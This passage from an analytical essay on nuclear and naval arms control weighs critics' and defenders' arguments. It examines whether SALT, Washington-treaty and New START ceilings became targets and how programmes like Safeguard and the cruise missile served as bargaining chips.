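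Dodge's study, published in August 2026, goes further. She identifies five fallacies in American policy, including the beliefs that negotiations improve relations by themselves and that American weapons drive other countries' buildups. She recommends that every American negotiating team include a "red team" to watch for these errors, and she thinks the United States would probably be safer without the kind of treaties it has usually signed. Her best recent evidence is New START, which supporters credited with improving relations with Russia a few years before the 2014 invasion of Ukraine. She is less careful than Gray about what drives buildups, writing that adversaries arm "with minimal regard" for what the United States does. Gray thought Soviet spending eventually followed large changes in American spending.

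She also argues that democracies observe even the "spirit" of a treaty while authoritarian governments break it when it suits them. This is a serious charge, but it contradicts the idea that agreements have no effect, since a treaty that restrained only the law-abiding side would have a large effect. The record is also less one-sided than she suggests. Perkovich agrees that Russia cheated on the INF Treaty and several others. But he notes that the Soviet Union corrected its main violation of the ABM Treaty, an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that the United States later left both that treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran while the other side was complying.

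In *Arms Control Paradox*, Nelson (2026) uses Gray's phrase for a different problem. Governments urgently need agreements to reduce uncertainty about new technologies, the private companies developing them and a growing number of military rivals, but the same uncertainty makes agreements very hard to reach. In an earlier working paper, *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (Nelson, 2018), she pointed out that officials who try to reduce uncertainty through arms control are themselves affected by that uncertainty. Her argument does not depend on hostility. It is also compatible with Vaynman's, which concerns doubts about a rival's intentions that can make a government more willing to take a chance on an agreement.

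### Gray and the disarmament critics

Gray agreed with Myrdal and Forsberg that arms control had failed to stop the growth of arsenals, and with the critics of technostrategic language that its specialists had lost sight of what mattered. In 1984 he complained that agreements drew attention to the "strategically irrelevant question" of whether the two sides' forces were roughly equal. While Cohn wanted the experts to think about the people the weapons would burn, Gray wanted them to think about what each side could do with its forces in a conflict.

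Dodge and Forsberg both believe that negotiations calm the public. Forsberg thought that talks left governments free to go on building weapons, while Dodge fears that they give democracies an excuse not to rearm.

Myrdal and Gray disagree most sharply about the superpower rivalry. Myrdal thought the superpowers shared an interest in dominating everyone else, whereas Gray thought their hostility was real and led them to build the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is compatible with Gray's view, because it limited neither superpower's arsenal, but it is hard to call the treaty unimportant. Gray's argument also counts against the left's alternatives. If hostile governments accept only limits that barely constrain them, a freeze or a complete test ban should have been even harder to obtain than SALT.

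Kaldor came closest to Gray's position. In 1982, three years before Gorbachev came to power, Gray asked whether controlling the arms race would first require "a major change in the nature of the Soviet polity", and wrote that anyone who thought so could only be pessimistic about arms control. Kaldor also thought politics in the east had to change, but she believed western campaigners could help.

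## The defenders' case for arms control

Defenders of arms control judge an agreement by whether it makes war less likely. They think critics on the left and the right are wrong to judge arms control by the growth of nuclear arsenals, because two countries can cut their weapons and end up in more danger.

### Measures other than the size of the arsenal

*Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, a Cold War text from the Hudson Institute, warned that very small American and Soviet forces might be less intimidating and easier to destroy, which would make some ways of starting a nuclear war more plausible. It also pointed out that the American stockpile shrank by 30 percent between 1967 and 1983. No treaty required that reduction, and in the same years MIRVs gave each side more reason to fire first in a crisis. Stockpile totals alone therefore don't show whether arms control was working,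 so the rise in the Soviet total isn't enough to show that it was failing.

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of his 1960 essay, Schelling judged a device by whether it gave either side more reason to strike first, but he admitted that this test was hard to use. A reconnaissance satellite might warn a country of an attack and so deter the attacker, or it might supply the attacker with targets. Experts would disagree, the public might not follow the argument, and by the time governments had decided which satellites to allow, new evidence might show that they had chosen the wrong ones.

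Besides the incentive to strike first, defenders consider predictability, each side's knowledge of the other's forces, and cost. Predictability matters because weapons take years to build. A government that cannot tell how many missiles its rival will have in ten years must still decide how many to order now, and will probably plan for the worst.

New START did more than limit weapons. *New START Expired* (Bunn, 2026) lists what ended with the treaty: limits on warheads and launchers, data exchanges, inspections, a joint commission for disputes, agreed counting rules, and a ban on interfering with the satellites and other national systems that each side used to watch the other. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) argues that the world lost something in February 2026 even if neither country builds another weapon. Much of it was already gone, since inspections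 stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. By August 2026, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the two governments had no dialogue on the subject.

The claim that arms control saved money is weaker. *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass 1987), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, tested common beliefs about arms control against its history, including the belief that agreements lull the United States into spending less on defence. According to a review in Foreign Affairs, the evidence pointed to "quite the contrary". This finding is a good answer to people like Dodge, who fear complacency, but it makes an overall saving harder to claim. Defenders can still say that particular agreements saved money on particular weapons, and they usually cite the ABM Treaty.

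### Bunn's reply to the sceptics

In the summer of 1990, as the Warsaw Pact collapsed and governments cut their forces without waiting for treaties, some people asked whether negotiations would now just get in the way. Bunn (1990) responded to them in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*. He edited *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine, but he agreed that negotiated arms control was slow and that it "often justifies new weapons as bargaining chips". He expected START to cut long-range forces by only 10 to 20 percent, not the half that governments advertised, and to leave each side with an arsenal about as large as when the talks began in 1982.

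His main argument was that treaties make cuts harder to reverse. The superpowers made reciprocal gestures in 1963 and 1964, but the only restraint that survived was the partial test ban, a ratified treaty. Reagan abandoned the unratified SALT II with moderate political damage, but he could not undo the ABM Treaty.

Later events give this argument less support. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. The largest American cut followed Bush's announcement in 1991. No treaty required it, yet the American stockpile has never climbed back. Ratification seems to make changing course harder, but still not very hard.

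Bunn's argument about information was stronger. A government that withdraws weapons on its own has no duty to show anyone where they went. In 1990 the West was confused about what the Soviet army was doing with the equipment of the divisions leaving eastern Europe, and such doubt can spoil the trust the withdrawal was meant to build.

Bunn also thought negotiations allowed deeper cuts, because a leader could point to the other side's reductions when defending his own. In one of his examples, the Bush administration was resisting substantial cuts in NATO's forces until the Soviet Union had signed a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Bunn took this as proof that Washington needed a treaty before it could reduce its forces. A sceptic would say that the prospect of a treaty gave Washington a reason to keep forces it might otherwise have given up.

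Bunn's best argument was that negotiators could choose which weapons to cut better than budget officials, who go after expensive weapons that may not be the ones that alarm other countries. The Pentagon's budget was shrinking in 1990, yet it was pressing ahead with weapons to destroy satellites, which both sides relied on for warning of an attack. Bunn wanted a second START treaty that would abolish land-based missiles with multiple warheads and leave each side about 3,000 long-range warheads. He cited a 1988 study by analysts from the Brookings Institution and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which found that well-designed reductions to that level could almost eliminate even a theoretical advantage from striking first.

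The low total was part of the design because only deep cuts made single-warhead missiles affordable. START would probably leave each side with 1,500 to 3,000 warheads on land-based missiles, and putting each on its own missile would have been absurdly expensive. Bunn also saw "no plausible reason" for the United States to keep more than 10,000 long-range warheads, over twice as many as in 1968. This objection, which Myrdal would have shared, shows that defenders of arms control don't always ignore totals.

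### Jervis and the causes of war

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, sympathized with the defenders but thought their case was incomplete. In his 1991 essay *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, he wrote that if arms control aims to make war less likely, it must rest on a theory of what causes war. He found that the field's founders had relied mostly on one cause, the fear that the other side is about to attack.

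Many people think that the First World War grew out of mutual fear and the Second out of a failure to stand up to an aggressor, although Jervis notes that neither war closely fits the model associated with it. The two models lead to opposite policies on an enemy's missiles. If fear causes wars, the United States should have wanted Soviet missiles to be safe from attack, so that Moscow had no need to fire early. If weakness causes wars, it should have wanted to be able to destroy those missiles, so that its threats were believable. The same strategists often held both views. According to Jervis, Schelling stressed reassurance when he wrote about arms control and resolve when he wrote about deterrence.

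Jervis also thought the usual account of crisis stability compares striking first with being struck first but ignores how a government expects to fare if peace continues. A small calculation shows why this matters. Let *P* be the value of continued peace to a government, *F* the value of striking first and *S* the value of waiting and being attacked. If the government puts the chance of an attack at *q*, waiting is worth *qS* + (1 − *q*)*P*. Striking first looks better once *q* is greater than (*P* − *F*)/(*P* − *S*). The values below are made up.

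| Government | Peace | Striking first | Being struck first | Strikes if it puts the chance of an attack above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content, large first-strike advantage | 0 | −80 | −100 | 80% |
| Content, small first-strike advantage | 0 | −95 | −100 | 95% |
| Expects decline, large first-strike advantage | −75 | −80 | −100 | 20% |
| Expects decline, small first-strike advantage | −75 | −95 | −100 | 80% |

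A government that expects to decline and would gain little from a surprise attack is as ready to strike as a content government that would gain a lot. Political despair can therefore cancel everything arms control achieved. But in the table, reducing the first-strike advantage moves the declining government's threshold by 60 points and the content one's by 15, so arms control does the most good where relations are worst. Gray would object that governments can't reach arms control agreements when relations are that bad.

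Jervis was close to Gray on several points. He found it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off immediately after it began. States usually fight over territory, dominance or ideology. He also thought the recent successes of arms control owed less to ingenuity or technology than to changes inside the Soviet Union.

Gray had argued that the United States could not accept a stability that ruled out using nuclear weapons first, because it had promised to defend western Europe. Jervis replied that no one can be sure a limited war will stay limited. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. The fear of such accidents restrains governments even when both sides' missiles are safe from attack.

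That reply implies a limit on what arms control can achieve. If agreements ever made crises seem safe, leaders would feel freer to start them. Schelling and Halperin noted this in 1961, writing that measures against total war might make local wars more likely and that this could be a reasonable trade-off.

A defender can meet part of Jervis's objection by pointing to agreements that dealt with a political quarrel. The 1963 test ban is the best candidate. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes it as part of an unwritten bargain in which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, thought Moscow might regard a West German bomb as grounds for war. If this account is right, the treaty did little to restrain the superpowers' own arsenals but helped to settle a dispute that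 could have started a war, although the wider political bargain probably contributed more to the settlement than the test ban itself.

Jervis did not reject the theory. Because a nuclear war would be so destructive, he found it hard to see how one could start unless a government believed that war was coming anyway and that it was better to strike first. Arms controllers had worried about this scenario since 1960.

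### Schelling's complaint

By the mid-1980s Schelling himself was unhappy with the negotiations. He published "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" in the winter 1985/86 issue of Foreign Affairs, and Krepon quotes it at length in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). Schelling called the talks on offensive weapons "mostly mindless, without a guiding philosophy", and described the ABM Treaty as both the high point and the end point of successful arms control. He wrote that it often looked as if the negotiations "are driving the arms race".

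His explanation was that negotiators had become interested in the number of weapons instead of their character. They insisted on matching whatever the other side had, whether or not it was worth having. As Cameron summarizes the complaint, they neglected accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads available for each target, which decide whether a first strike could work. He still preferred weapons that could retaliate but not disarm the other side. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, he thought the search for a way to hide the MX on land was the height of foolishness, because the obvious place for it was at sea.

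Arms controllers had a respectable reason to start counting weapons. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay from the Reagan years, recalls that they first wanted equal numbers because equality would make forces hard to destroy. After MIRVs, equal numbers no longer had that effect, but negotiators kept counting. Launcher totals were also easy to check and to explain to senators. Schelling's preferred approach was harder to check and explain, as he partly admitted in 1960.

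Schelling conceded a lot to the critics. He agreed that the talks had failed to restrain the most dangerous weapons and might be encouraging some of them, though he wrote only "looks as if" and did not say that they caused a buildup. He also confirmed Forsberg's account of the profession when he wrote that hardly anyone who took arms control seriously believed in zero as the goal. But she thought the experts cared too little about reductions, whereas he complained that nobody had given a convincing reason for wanting smaller numbers, apart from saving money.

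Other defenders thought this went too far. Krepon replied that numbers show whether countries are moving in a safer direction, and that reductions help hold the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. He added that governments build large arsenals once they decide they must be able to destroy the other side's weapons, so a high total is often a symptom of what Schelling feared. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who wrote about arms control, accepted in Daedalus in 1991 that mindless reductions could be destabilizing. He thought negotiators could avoid that mistake and that successive numerical limits could bring the competition under control.

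### What would count as failure

If a growing arsenal does not refute the case for arms control, some other evidence must be able to. The absence of nuclear war cannot settle the question. In *Why Arms Control?*, a defence of the treaties, Wolfsthal (2020) attributes America's survival to diplomacy, military decisions "and a good deal of luck", and nobody can say how much each contributed. Brodie thought war was very unlikely anyway. Jervis answered that arms control may have helped make it unlikely, which is possible but equally hard to check.

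The defenders' more modest measures are easier to test:

| Measure | What would count as failure | The record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive to strike first | More of each side's forces become vulnerable while an agreement is in force | Failure for missiles in silos after 1972; submarines stayed safe |
| Predictability | Governments forecast each other's forces no better than before | Requires comparing old intelligence forecasts with what each side built |
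| Knowledge of the other side | Governments can see or inspect less than before | Large gains under the INF Treaty and START I, since lost |
| Money not spent | Spending on the limited weapons rises as fast as it would have without limits | Depends on an estimate of what each side would otherwise have built |

The defence of arms control can be wrong, and Schelling said that the talks on offensive weapons had gone wrong on first-strike incentives. But a defender who loses on one measure can move to another. SALT I did badly on first-strike incentives, but it made launcher numbers more predictable. Almost any treaty will do well on at least one measure, so a fair test would require its supporters to say in advance which one they expect that to be. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Reagan and was sceptical of treaties, set a similar standard in *Arms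 Control With and Without Agreements*, where he judged agreements by their effects. On that basis he approved of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and dismissed the naval treaties and other arms pacts between the world wars.

The meaning of "stability" is another problem. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the Reagan and Bush administrations kept the term but changed its meaning in ways that favoured American forces. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, argues that the Soviet Union never shared the American aim and sought more counterforce and better protection for its own territory. If each government can define stability to suit its weapons, the first row of the table is a test only when someone outside the government does the measuring.

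Whether arms control has succeeded since 1990 depends heavily on the measure used. Bunn hoped for 3,000 long-range warheads on each side and no land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The two countries went well below his number, and New START allowed only 1,550 deployed warheads by its counting rules. They also agreed to ban those missiles in START II, signed in 1993, but the ban never took effect. Krepon blames George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin for discarding both that ban and the ABM Treaty in 2002, and describes how Putin then put new multiple-warhead missiles in silos, about the worst choice by Schelling's standards. Defenders who cite the smaller arsenals as a success are using the measure that Schelling rejected, and the same period went badly by his own.

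## Treaty ceilings that became targets

Schelling's remark that the negotiations seemed to be driving the arms race did not explain how. The simplest way would be for governments to build up to whatever number a treaty allows. Gerald Ford appeared to describe this on 2 December 1974, eight days after he and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings for the treaty that became SALT II. A reporter noted that the United States was below the new ceiling and asked whether Ford would try to reach it. According to the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974), Ford answered that he intended to stay below it, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling".

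Critics of ceilings often conflate three effects. Negotiators may set a ceiling at or above the forces that both sides already have, which restrains little but creates no new weapons. A government may build up to a permitted number that it would not otherwise have reached; the ceiling acts as a target only in this case. Or a government may respect the ceiling and put its effort into weapons that the treaty does not count. Distinguishing these effects requires knowing what each government planned before the treaty, since a government with a force exactly at the limit might have built either fewer or more weapons without it.

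### The SALT ceilings and the forces beneath them

The table compares four limits from the 1970s with earlier plans and later forces. The SALT I limits come from the text of the agreement in NTI's *SALT I*, and most of the Vladivostok figures come from the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history of the talks. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the 1978 force figures, which the two governments declared to each other for SALT II.

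| Limit | Starting force | Ceiling | Plan or forecast without the ceiling | Force in November 1978 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American submarine launchers, SALT I | 656 | 710 | No new submarines before the late 1970s | 656 |
| Soviet submarine launchers, SALT I | 740, including those under construction | 950 | Over 1,000 by 1977 (American estimate) | 950 |
| American delivery vehicles, Vladivostok | About 2,200 in 1972 | 2,400 | 1,976 | 2,284 |
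| Soviet delivery vehicles, Vladivostok | About 2,500 in 1972 | 2,400 | Over 2,400 (American estimate) | 2,504 |

SALT I let each side exceed its starting number of submarine launchers only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, on land or at sea. The Soviet Union went exactly to its ceiling under this rule, while the United States added no launchers. Both had ceilings, so having one can't explain the difference, and their building programmes explain it better. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of the signing, the next American missile submarine could not arrive before 1978, while Soviet yards were producing eight or nine a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years, whereas SALT I permitted 62.

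This makes 950 look more like a limit on the buildup than a target for it. But the estimate describes what the shipyards could produce, which may be more than Soviet leaders wanted, and it comes from the side that had just negotiated the agreement. The Soviet Union also cut its land-based launchers from 1,618 to 1,398 in exchange for the extra submarine launchers, so its combined total fell from 2,358 to 2,348.

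The Vladivostok ceiling was well above what American planners wanted. In October 1974 Henry Kissinger told Ford that the current programme came to 1,976 delivery vehicles: 1,000 missiles on land, 736 on submarines and 240 B-1 bombers. Even reaching 2,200 would mean keeping obsolete weapons or buying extra ones, both of which Kissinger thought expensive and unnecessary. Brezhnev had just offered a deal that allowed the Soviet Union 2,400 and the United States 2,200. Kissinger saw no military harm in the difference, but he warned that accepting it would hurt Ford politically, so the Americans held out for equal numbers. Earlier that year he had told Ford he wanted a ceiling "beyond which we wouldn't go anyway", according to a transcript on Wikisource.

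Equality therefore allowed the United States 424 more delivery vehicles than it planned to have. It also helps explain why Ford spoke of an obligation, since a country that stays below an equal ceiling can seem to have accepted second place. Yet the obligation changed little. Ford said that strategic spending would stay roughly level apart from inflation, and the new weapons he named, the Trident submarine and the B-1, were already in Kissinger's total. Jimmy Carter then cancelled the B-1. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers in both 1972 and 1978. Its 1978 total is higher than Kissinger's figure mainly because it still owned 574 heavy bombers, most of them old B-52s. The United States did not build these bombers to reach the ceiling, though the ceiling may have made it easier to keep them.

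The two leaders had also agreed that each side could put MIRVs on no more than 1,320 missiles. The American programme included 1,286 missiles with MIRVs (550 Minuteman, 496 Poseidon and 240 Trident), 34 fewer than the ceiling. Aviation Week (1974) therefore had good grounds to argue in an editorial that both countries could "do pretty much what they already contemplated".

The final text of SALT II was a little tighter. It kept the limit of 2,400 delivery vehicles and would have lowered it to 2,250 in 1981. On the 1978 figures, the United States would have had to remove 34 and the Soviet Union 254. The treaty was much looser on MIRVs, allowing each side 1,200 missile launchers with MIRVs when the United States had 1,046 and the Soviet Union 752. The Soviet number had risen by 48 in the seven months before the signing and could rise by another 448.

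Ceilings tend to be high because high ceilings are easy to agree on. In 1972 Kissinger's committee on the talks considered three ceilings for both sides: the Soviet total of 2,500, the American total of 2,200, and about 1,500. Kissinger thought the Soviet total would be the easiest to negotiate, though he doubted Congress would pay for an American buildup to match it. He believed 1,500 would improve the strategic balance, but his officials had not yet worked out a proposal.

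### Cruisers after 1922

The Washington treaty fixed the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It set no total for cruisers, which are smaller and faster, but limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies soon began building ships to those limits, known as treaty cruisers. By 1927, the British Empire was building thirteen, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had started two of the eight that Congress had authorized in 1924 (Braisted 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*).

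The American navy had considered a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns before the treaty. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Preliminary Design Plan for a "10000 Ton Scout" Cruiser*, one of the drawings that led to the navy's first treaty cruisers, shows a ship with eight such guns. It dates from March 1921, almost eight months before the Washington conference opened. Other drawings from that winter show an 8,250-ton ship with six guns and a 12,000-ton ship that was too large to afford, according to the warship history site Shipscribe. These tonnages included some fuel, which the treaty's measure excluded, so the 10,000-ton design matches the treaty limit only approximately.

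Because the treaty limited the ship to 10,000 tons, designers tried to fit as much firepower as possible into that weight. A sketch from November 1923, Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"*, had twelve 8-inch guns and almost no armour, but still proved too heavy and too costly. The two ships the navy eventually built had ten guns each.

Britain is a likelier example of a navy that built up to the permitted size. It had trade routes all over the world to patrol, so it needed many cruisers more than large ones, and at the 1927 Geneva conference it tried to restrict the 10,000-ton type. Yet it was building more of them than anyone else. The treaty may not have been the cause, though. In January 1920 an American admiral told a British officer that no cruiser smaller than 10,000 tons could carry enough fuel to be of much use in the Pacific, according to a passage from Norman Friedman's *British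 Cruisers* quoted in an online forum thread, *AHC/WI*. If the British expected the Americans to build such ships, they had a reason to match them with or without a treaty.

The treaty did not, however, limit the number of cruisers. According to Friedman, the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised on American shipbuilding, asked for thirty cruisers with 8-inch guns in 1920. The government was unenthusiastic, and even a plan for five failed in 1921. The treaty then stopped battleship construction for ten years. Congress authorized eight of the cruisers in 1924, and by February 1929 the United States had 23 built, under construction or authorized. British and Japanese building was one reason, so the treaty can't account for the whole change. But politicians who had refused to pay for cruisers before 1922 paid for them afterwards, which is better evidence of effort moving into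 weapons a treaty doesn't limit than anything in the SALT record.

The American programme also shows why a force that matches a ceiling is weak evidence that the ceiling became a target. At Geneva the Americans proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each. The British wanted about 600,000 tons, and the conference failed without setting a limit. The United States then adopted a programme that would give it just over 300,000 tons. The General Board had decided what the navy needed and used roughly the same figure for the proposal and the programme. If the conference had agreed to the American limit, the same programme would have looked like a navy building up to its ceiling.

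### Russian forces under New START

New START is a better test because both governments declared their forces twice a year and Russia began far below one of the ceilings. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers from February 2018. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* recounts some American opponents' objection that Russia could add delivery vehicles while the United States had to give some up.

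Before New START entered into force, Russian defence minister Anatoly Serdyukov told the upper house of parliament, "The treaty doesn't constrain us in any way," according to The Moscow Times' *Federation Council Ratifies New START* (2011). He expected Russia to remain below the treaty's limits even after ten years of new deployments.

The table's first and last rows come from the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, in *Some New START data released* (2011) and *New START numbers as of 1 Sept* (2022). The 2012 and 2014 rows come from the 2012 and 2015 editions of the State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The 2018 row comes from Kristensen's *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* (2018).

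| Date | Russian deployed missiles and bombers | Russian deployed warheads | American deployed missiles and bombers | American deployed warheads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2011 | 521 | 1,537 | 882 | 1,800 |
| September 2012 | 491 | 1,499 | 806 | 1,722 |
| September 2014 | 528 | 1,643 | 794 | 1,642 |
| February 2018 | 527 | 1,444 | 652 | 1,350 |
| September 2022 | 540 | 1,549 | 659 | 1,420 |
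| Limit | 700 | 1,550 | 700 | 1,550 |

Over more than eleven years, Russia added 19 missiles and bombers and was still 160 below the treaty ceiling. This was what Serdyukov had said it would do, and the ceiling did not become a target.

Eric Edelman, a former American under secretary of defense, wrote in 2021 for CSBA, a Washington research centre, that New START entitled both sides to build up their warheads and that Russia had done so. He based this on the treaty's rule that each bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it carried. By the treaty's count, Russia had a net increase of 12 warheads. That count can't show whether Russia acquired more weapons for its bombers, so it neither supports nor refutes his claim.

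In 2014, Russia was 93 warheads above the treaty limit, which was not yet binding. Kristensen reports that Russia then reduced the number of warheads on some of its missiles to comply. Its last declaration was one warhead below the limit, but because Russia had already been above the limit, this is not good evidence that the limit encouraged a buildup.

The United States may have treated the treaty ceilings as minimums. A separate limit of 800 covered all launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The United States cut its total from 1,124 to exactly 800 and stopped. According to Kristensen, the American military had insisted on a higher launcher limit than Russia proposed, so the limit suited its existing plans. However, the United States probably would not have gone lower without a treaty. Opponents at the Heritage Foundation complained that the common ceilings required only the United States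 to make reductions.

### Weapons the treaties did not count

SALT I did not limit MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads, partly because the United States was ahead in them. With three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and one on each of the other 504 missiles, the 1,054 American launchers on land held 2,154 warheads.

| American land-based missiles | Launchers | Warheads |
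| --- | --- | --- |
| One warhead on every missile | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| Three warheads on 550 missiles | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| Three warheads on every missile | 1,054 | 3,162 |

A treaty that fixes only *L* treats all three forces as identical. The Vladivostok agreement also fixed *M*, at 1,320, but not *k*. If each bomber counts as one warhead, a side at both ceilings would have 5,040 warheads with three on each MIRVed missile and 14,280 with ten. A reporter asked Ford how he could call this a cap on the arms race when both sides could keep adding warheads to bigger missiles. Ford replied that the agreement limited delivery vehicles and that the freedom to add warheads was one of its benefits.

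The Pentagon's history states that "superpower arms racing was in fact exacerbated" because the SALT agreements did not limit MIRV technology and allowed modernization. The dates don't support this for American MIRVs. The United States had moved from adding launchers to adding warheads two years before SALT I, when no treaty limited either, so the treaty's ceiling did not cause this shift.

The Soviet Union put much of its effort into larger missiles. SALT I prohibited both sides from enlarging their silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, but the negotiators could not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. According to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), the Soviet Union began replacing the SS-11 in 1974 with the SS-19, which was more than 60 percent larger in volume. The Foundation accused Moscow of using the agreements as "instruments for legitimizing the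 strategic buildup already initiated". Critics on the left similarly accused the United States of using arms control as cover for a buildup. But if the Soviet buildup had already begun, SALT I did not cause it. The Pentagon's history confirms that the Soviet Union was developing several new land-based missiles when Brezhnev signed the agreement.

Cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, come closer to showing a change of plan. In August 1975 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger that Moscow could not accept an agreement that gave the United States "11,000 free warheads" on bomber-launched cruise missiles by not counting them toward the 2,400 limit. He said the Soviet leadership had hoped to reduce military spending but would now need money for air defences and its own cruise missiles. Dobrynin was trying to stop an American weapon, so he had an obvious reason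 to say this. If it was true, the new spending was a response to the missile, and counting the missile in the treaty could have prevented it.

### Ceilings that stopped a higher plan

Defenders of arms control reply that even a high ceiling is useful if a government intended to go higher. Ford told the reporters that the Vladivostok limits were well below the forces that both sides would otherwise have had. The same day, he told his advisers that the limits were also below every intelligence estimate of what the Soviet Union might build without an agreement. The ceiling on total delivery vehicles was not much of an achievement, because the Soviet Union already had about 2,500 and needed to give up only about 100. Ford's claim matters more for MIRVs, because the Soviet Union was only beginning to deploy them and he believed that it planned to go substantially beyond the limit of 1,320.

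Forecasts of this kind deserve some suspicion, because officials usually publish them when they want support for a treaty. In 1972 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, told the Senate that SALT I had slowed Soviet missile deployments. Two years later the Soviet Union began deploying a new generation of missiles.

A country's own plans are better evidence of what it would have built without a treaty than its rival's guesses. In 1921 the General Board wanted the American and British battle fleets to grow to a million tons each. The Washington treaty set them on course for about 535,000 tons. Congress might never have paid for the larger fleet, just as it had refused to pay for the cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 did limit the number of large cruisers, and Congress had already approved the American plan for them. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the American allowance as 180,000 tons,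 enough for eighteen ships of the maximum size. The year before, the United States had 23 built, under construction or authorized, so the ceiling ruled out five of them.

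## Weapons promised or funded to obtain agreements

Governments have also paid for weapons to get an agreement at all, and these purchases do not appear in any treaty's ceilings. Sometimes a government funds a weapon as a bargaining chip. The rival must believe the weapon is coming, so the programme needs contracts, tests and officers who want it. By the time the rival makes an offer, the weapon's supporters may not want to trade it away.

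Weapons offered to secure ratification come later, when the government has a deal but needs consent at home. To win over an influential general or senator who doubts the treaty, the president promises or funds weapons that the treaty does not limit.

### Safeguard

The Safeguard missile defence programme survived in the Senate by one vote in August 1969. Its official purpose was to protect missile silos at first and cities later. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the defence official Paul Nitze, its main purpose was to give American negotiators leverage in the SALT talks. Nitze lobbied for it partly for that reason.

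The leverage worked even though the United States had built almost nothing. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports from American archives that the Soviet delegation quickly accepted an April 1970 proposal to limit each side to defending its capital. Moscow then offered a separate treaty on missile defences, but Henry Kissinger refused because he wanted to use Safeguard to restrain Soviet offensive missiles. In April 1971 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, agreed to discuss offensive limits before the treaty on defences was complete, which opened the way to SALT I.

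In August 1970, Richard Nixon offered a complete ban on missile defences, but the Soviet Union preferred to keep its system around Moscow. When the chief Soviet negotiator asked about a ban in July 1971, Nixon stopped his delegation from proposing one because he did not want to trade away all of the American system. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed each side two missile defence sites.

The talks eventually ended most of the Safeguard programme, but without them the United States would probably have built less of it or cancelled it sooner. The administration's *Special SALT BriefNotes* conceded that Congress would not pass the full system "under any circumstances" and tended to support a four-site version only as a bargaining chip.

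Nitze had worried that if the two governments signed an interim agreement and left reductions for later, Congress might stop paying for Safeguard, and the Soviet Union would then have no reason to give up its heaviest missiles. SALT I did leave those missiles in place.

### The cruise missile

In June 1972, within a month of the signing of SALT I, the Pentagon proposed a long-range cruise missile for submarines. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, points out that the proposal did not go through the long debate about purpose that was normal for American strategic weapons. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, wanted to show Moscow that the United States would keep pace with the Soviet buildup. His head of research, John Foster, worried that Soviet air defences might become able to stop ballistic warheads. Huisken finds neither argument convincing, but he finds clear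 evidence that officials wanted a bargaining chip. The Soviet Union had apparently refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles in SALT I, and American officials thought it would keep refusing until the United States had something comparable.

For two years the missile might have been easy to trade, because nobody in Washington was sure how to use it. In December 1974 a Pentagon review kept two programmes going, partly because two would be more useful in the talks than one. But the missile turned out to be very good. It fitted in a torpedo tube, looked about as big as a seagull on radar and flew more than 2,000 miles in tests. Its designers expected it to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target. Opponents of the B-1 bomber liked the air-launched version, several NATO governments became interested, and James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, wanted to use the missile with conventional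 warheads.

Kissinger still hoped to trade limits on cruise missiles for a SALT agreement. In a telephone call of December 1975, published by the National Security Archive (2014), he told Gerald Ford that "we have [a] SALT agreement within our grasp" and that they could "smash our opponents", including Donald Rumsfeld's Pentagon. The next month, he discussed a package in Moscow that would have banned sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. Bombers could have carried cruise missiles with ranges of up to 2,500 kilometres, but each such bomber would have counted against the limit on MIRVs. Huisken thinks that Kissinger accepted these terms subject to approval at home. The Defense Department objected, and in February the administration proposed leaving cruise missiles to a later treaty, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

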